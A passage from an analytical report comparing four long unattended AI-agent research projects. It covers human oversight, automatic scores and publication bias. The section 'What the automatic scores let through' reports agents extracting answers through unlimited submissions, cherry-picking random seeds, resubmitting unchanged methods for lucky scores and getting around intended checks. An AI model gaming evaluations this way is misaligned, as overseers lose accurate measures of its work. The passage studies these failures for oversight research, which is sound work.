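| Restarts | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 5 and 14, after crashes | One per method, about 30 per agent |
| Human touchpoints during the run | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 3 interventions; reviews not disclosed | Not disclosed |
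| Judge of the result | Automatic score | Automatic score | Authors of the original papers | Automatic scores |
| Result | 97% of the gap, against 23% for people; no clear gain in production | Larger model trained 11% faster | Both papers rejected | Better than the untrained model on a hidden test for all ten faults |

The touchpoint row has the most gaps, although the reports are otherwise fairly detailed. Even projects that disclose their agent-hours, costs and code may not report when anyone last looked at the work.

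Total agent-hours range from 48 to 800, but they are a poor measure of how long one agent can sustain a line of thought. Autoresearch needs only the current program and its score at any point. Chen and colleagues' agents start fresh for each method but keep their notes, much as the sessions in the C compiler project inherited the code. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had the greatest need to pursue one argument for days, and they performed worst.

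### Why people could stay away

Of the four projects, only the three with an automatic score made progress. Four projects on different problems can't prove that the score was the reason, but a score does let an agent discard bad ideas without human help. In autoresearch, the agent spends five minutes on a bad idea and then undoes it. About 97% of the 700 experiments produced no improvement, and nobody had to read them. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also received feedback, but a verdict of "reject" with a long list of faults doesn't show which idea is worth trying next. The reviews may not have measured quality at all, since a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

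Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, with one objective measure of success. That measure let the researchers specify what counted as success without having to approve each step. The agents did worse when researchers prescribed a fixed workflow. With more freedom, the agents tested ideas using little compute before committing to long training runs.

Much of the human work came before the agents started. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for every benchmark they considered. They used at least four benchmarks for each of ten faults, so they inspected at least 1,000 examples and 1,000 responses. At one minute each, this would take over 33 hours, though a team can reuse a good benchmark many times.

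When no score exists, an early check by a researcher might partly substitute for one. The personality agent dropped its other ideas after five hours, so a researcher who checked after six hours could have told it to return to them with nearly five days left. Kirgis and colleagues deliberately withheld that kind of help, so their result doesn't show how well the agents would have done after one useful conversation with a researcher on the first day.

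### What the automatic scores let through

Wen and colleagues allowed unlimited submissions to their scoring server, and some agents used it to extract the answers. On a yes-or-no test, for example, an agent could submit its answers, change one and submit again, and the change in score would show which answer was right. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of. Five answers would hardly change the score on a test with 1,000 questions, but the same method would work on all of them.

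Other agents trained with many random seeds (the numbers that set a training run's random choices), kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. On the maths data, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the weak teacher. On the coding data, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic found and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten for hundreds of hours of work. With any looser limit, they rationed their submissions and cheated anyway.

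Chen and colleagues built stronger defences against cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard. The 2.4% includes only cases their monitoring software caught, so the true share could be higher.

An honest agent can also do damage that the score doesn't reflect. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities, but their check for instruction-following used only 200 questions and could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 percentage points. The winning methods lowered that ability for all ten faults, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Each drop could be chance, but if the changes were independent and equally likely to go either way, all ten would be negative only about once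 in 1,000 tries. They aren't fully independent, because some faults share a model. The check tested each result separately, so it missed a pattern that a person looking at all ten together would see.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a worse case, in which research looks compelling but contains systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The risk is greatest on tasks that are hard to judge. Kirgis and colleagues had reviewers who had spent months on the same question, but few teams will have such reviewers for work they hand to an agent. No research score is designed to detect dangerous actions an agent takes during a run. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-horizon model after incidents in 2026.

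### Successful runs are the ones people publish

Published cases show that a long unattended run can succeed, but not how often, because researchers usually don't write about runs that produce nothing. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point about AI-written papers, since a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would give an 88% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9²⁰).

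Selective publication also distorts the evidence on how long runs last and how often people step in. When an agent goes wrong, a person watching it may intervene or stop the run, so failed runs tend to be shorter and to contain more interventions. If researchers publish only their successes, readers will overestimate how long typical runs last and underestimate how much help they need.

The published numbers also leave out earlier attempts. Wen and colleagues' 800 hours don't include the many development runs in which they learned how to set up their agents. They used the chat data for the main run because agents had found ways around the maths and coding data, so people had already watched agents fail or cheat, and had changed the project, before the five days began. Kirgis and colleagues mention another kind of help that the numbers don't show. On PostTrainBench, a test in which agents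 train small language models, someone manually told GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped early, according to a note beside its result.

Researchers can also choose to report failures selectively. Some of the core team behind the two rejected papers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and interpretation. They collected colleagues' predictions before the experiments, counted their two pilot runs, and released the reviews and the logs from one of the two projects so that others can check. Chen and colleagues report all ten of their faults and the total number of methods, which also makes it harder to hide bad results.

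Wen and colleagues point out that researchers usually publish only what worked, while agents record every dead end by default. A company that starts 50 overnight runs should therefore be able to list all 50 the next morning, with their lengths, restarts and results, even if it publishes only one.
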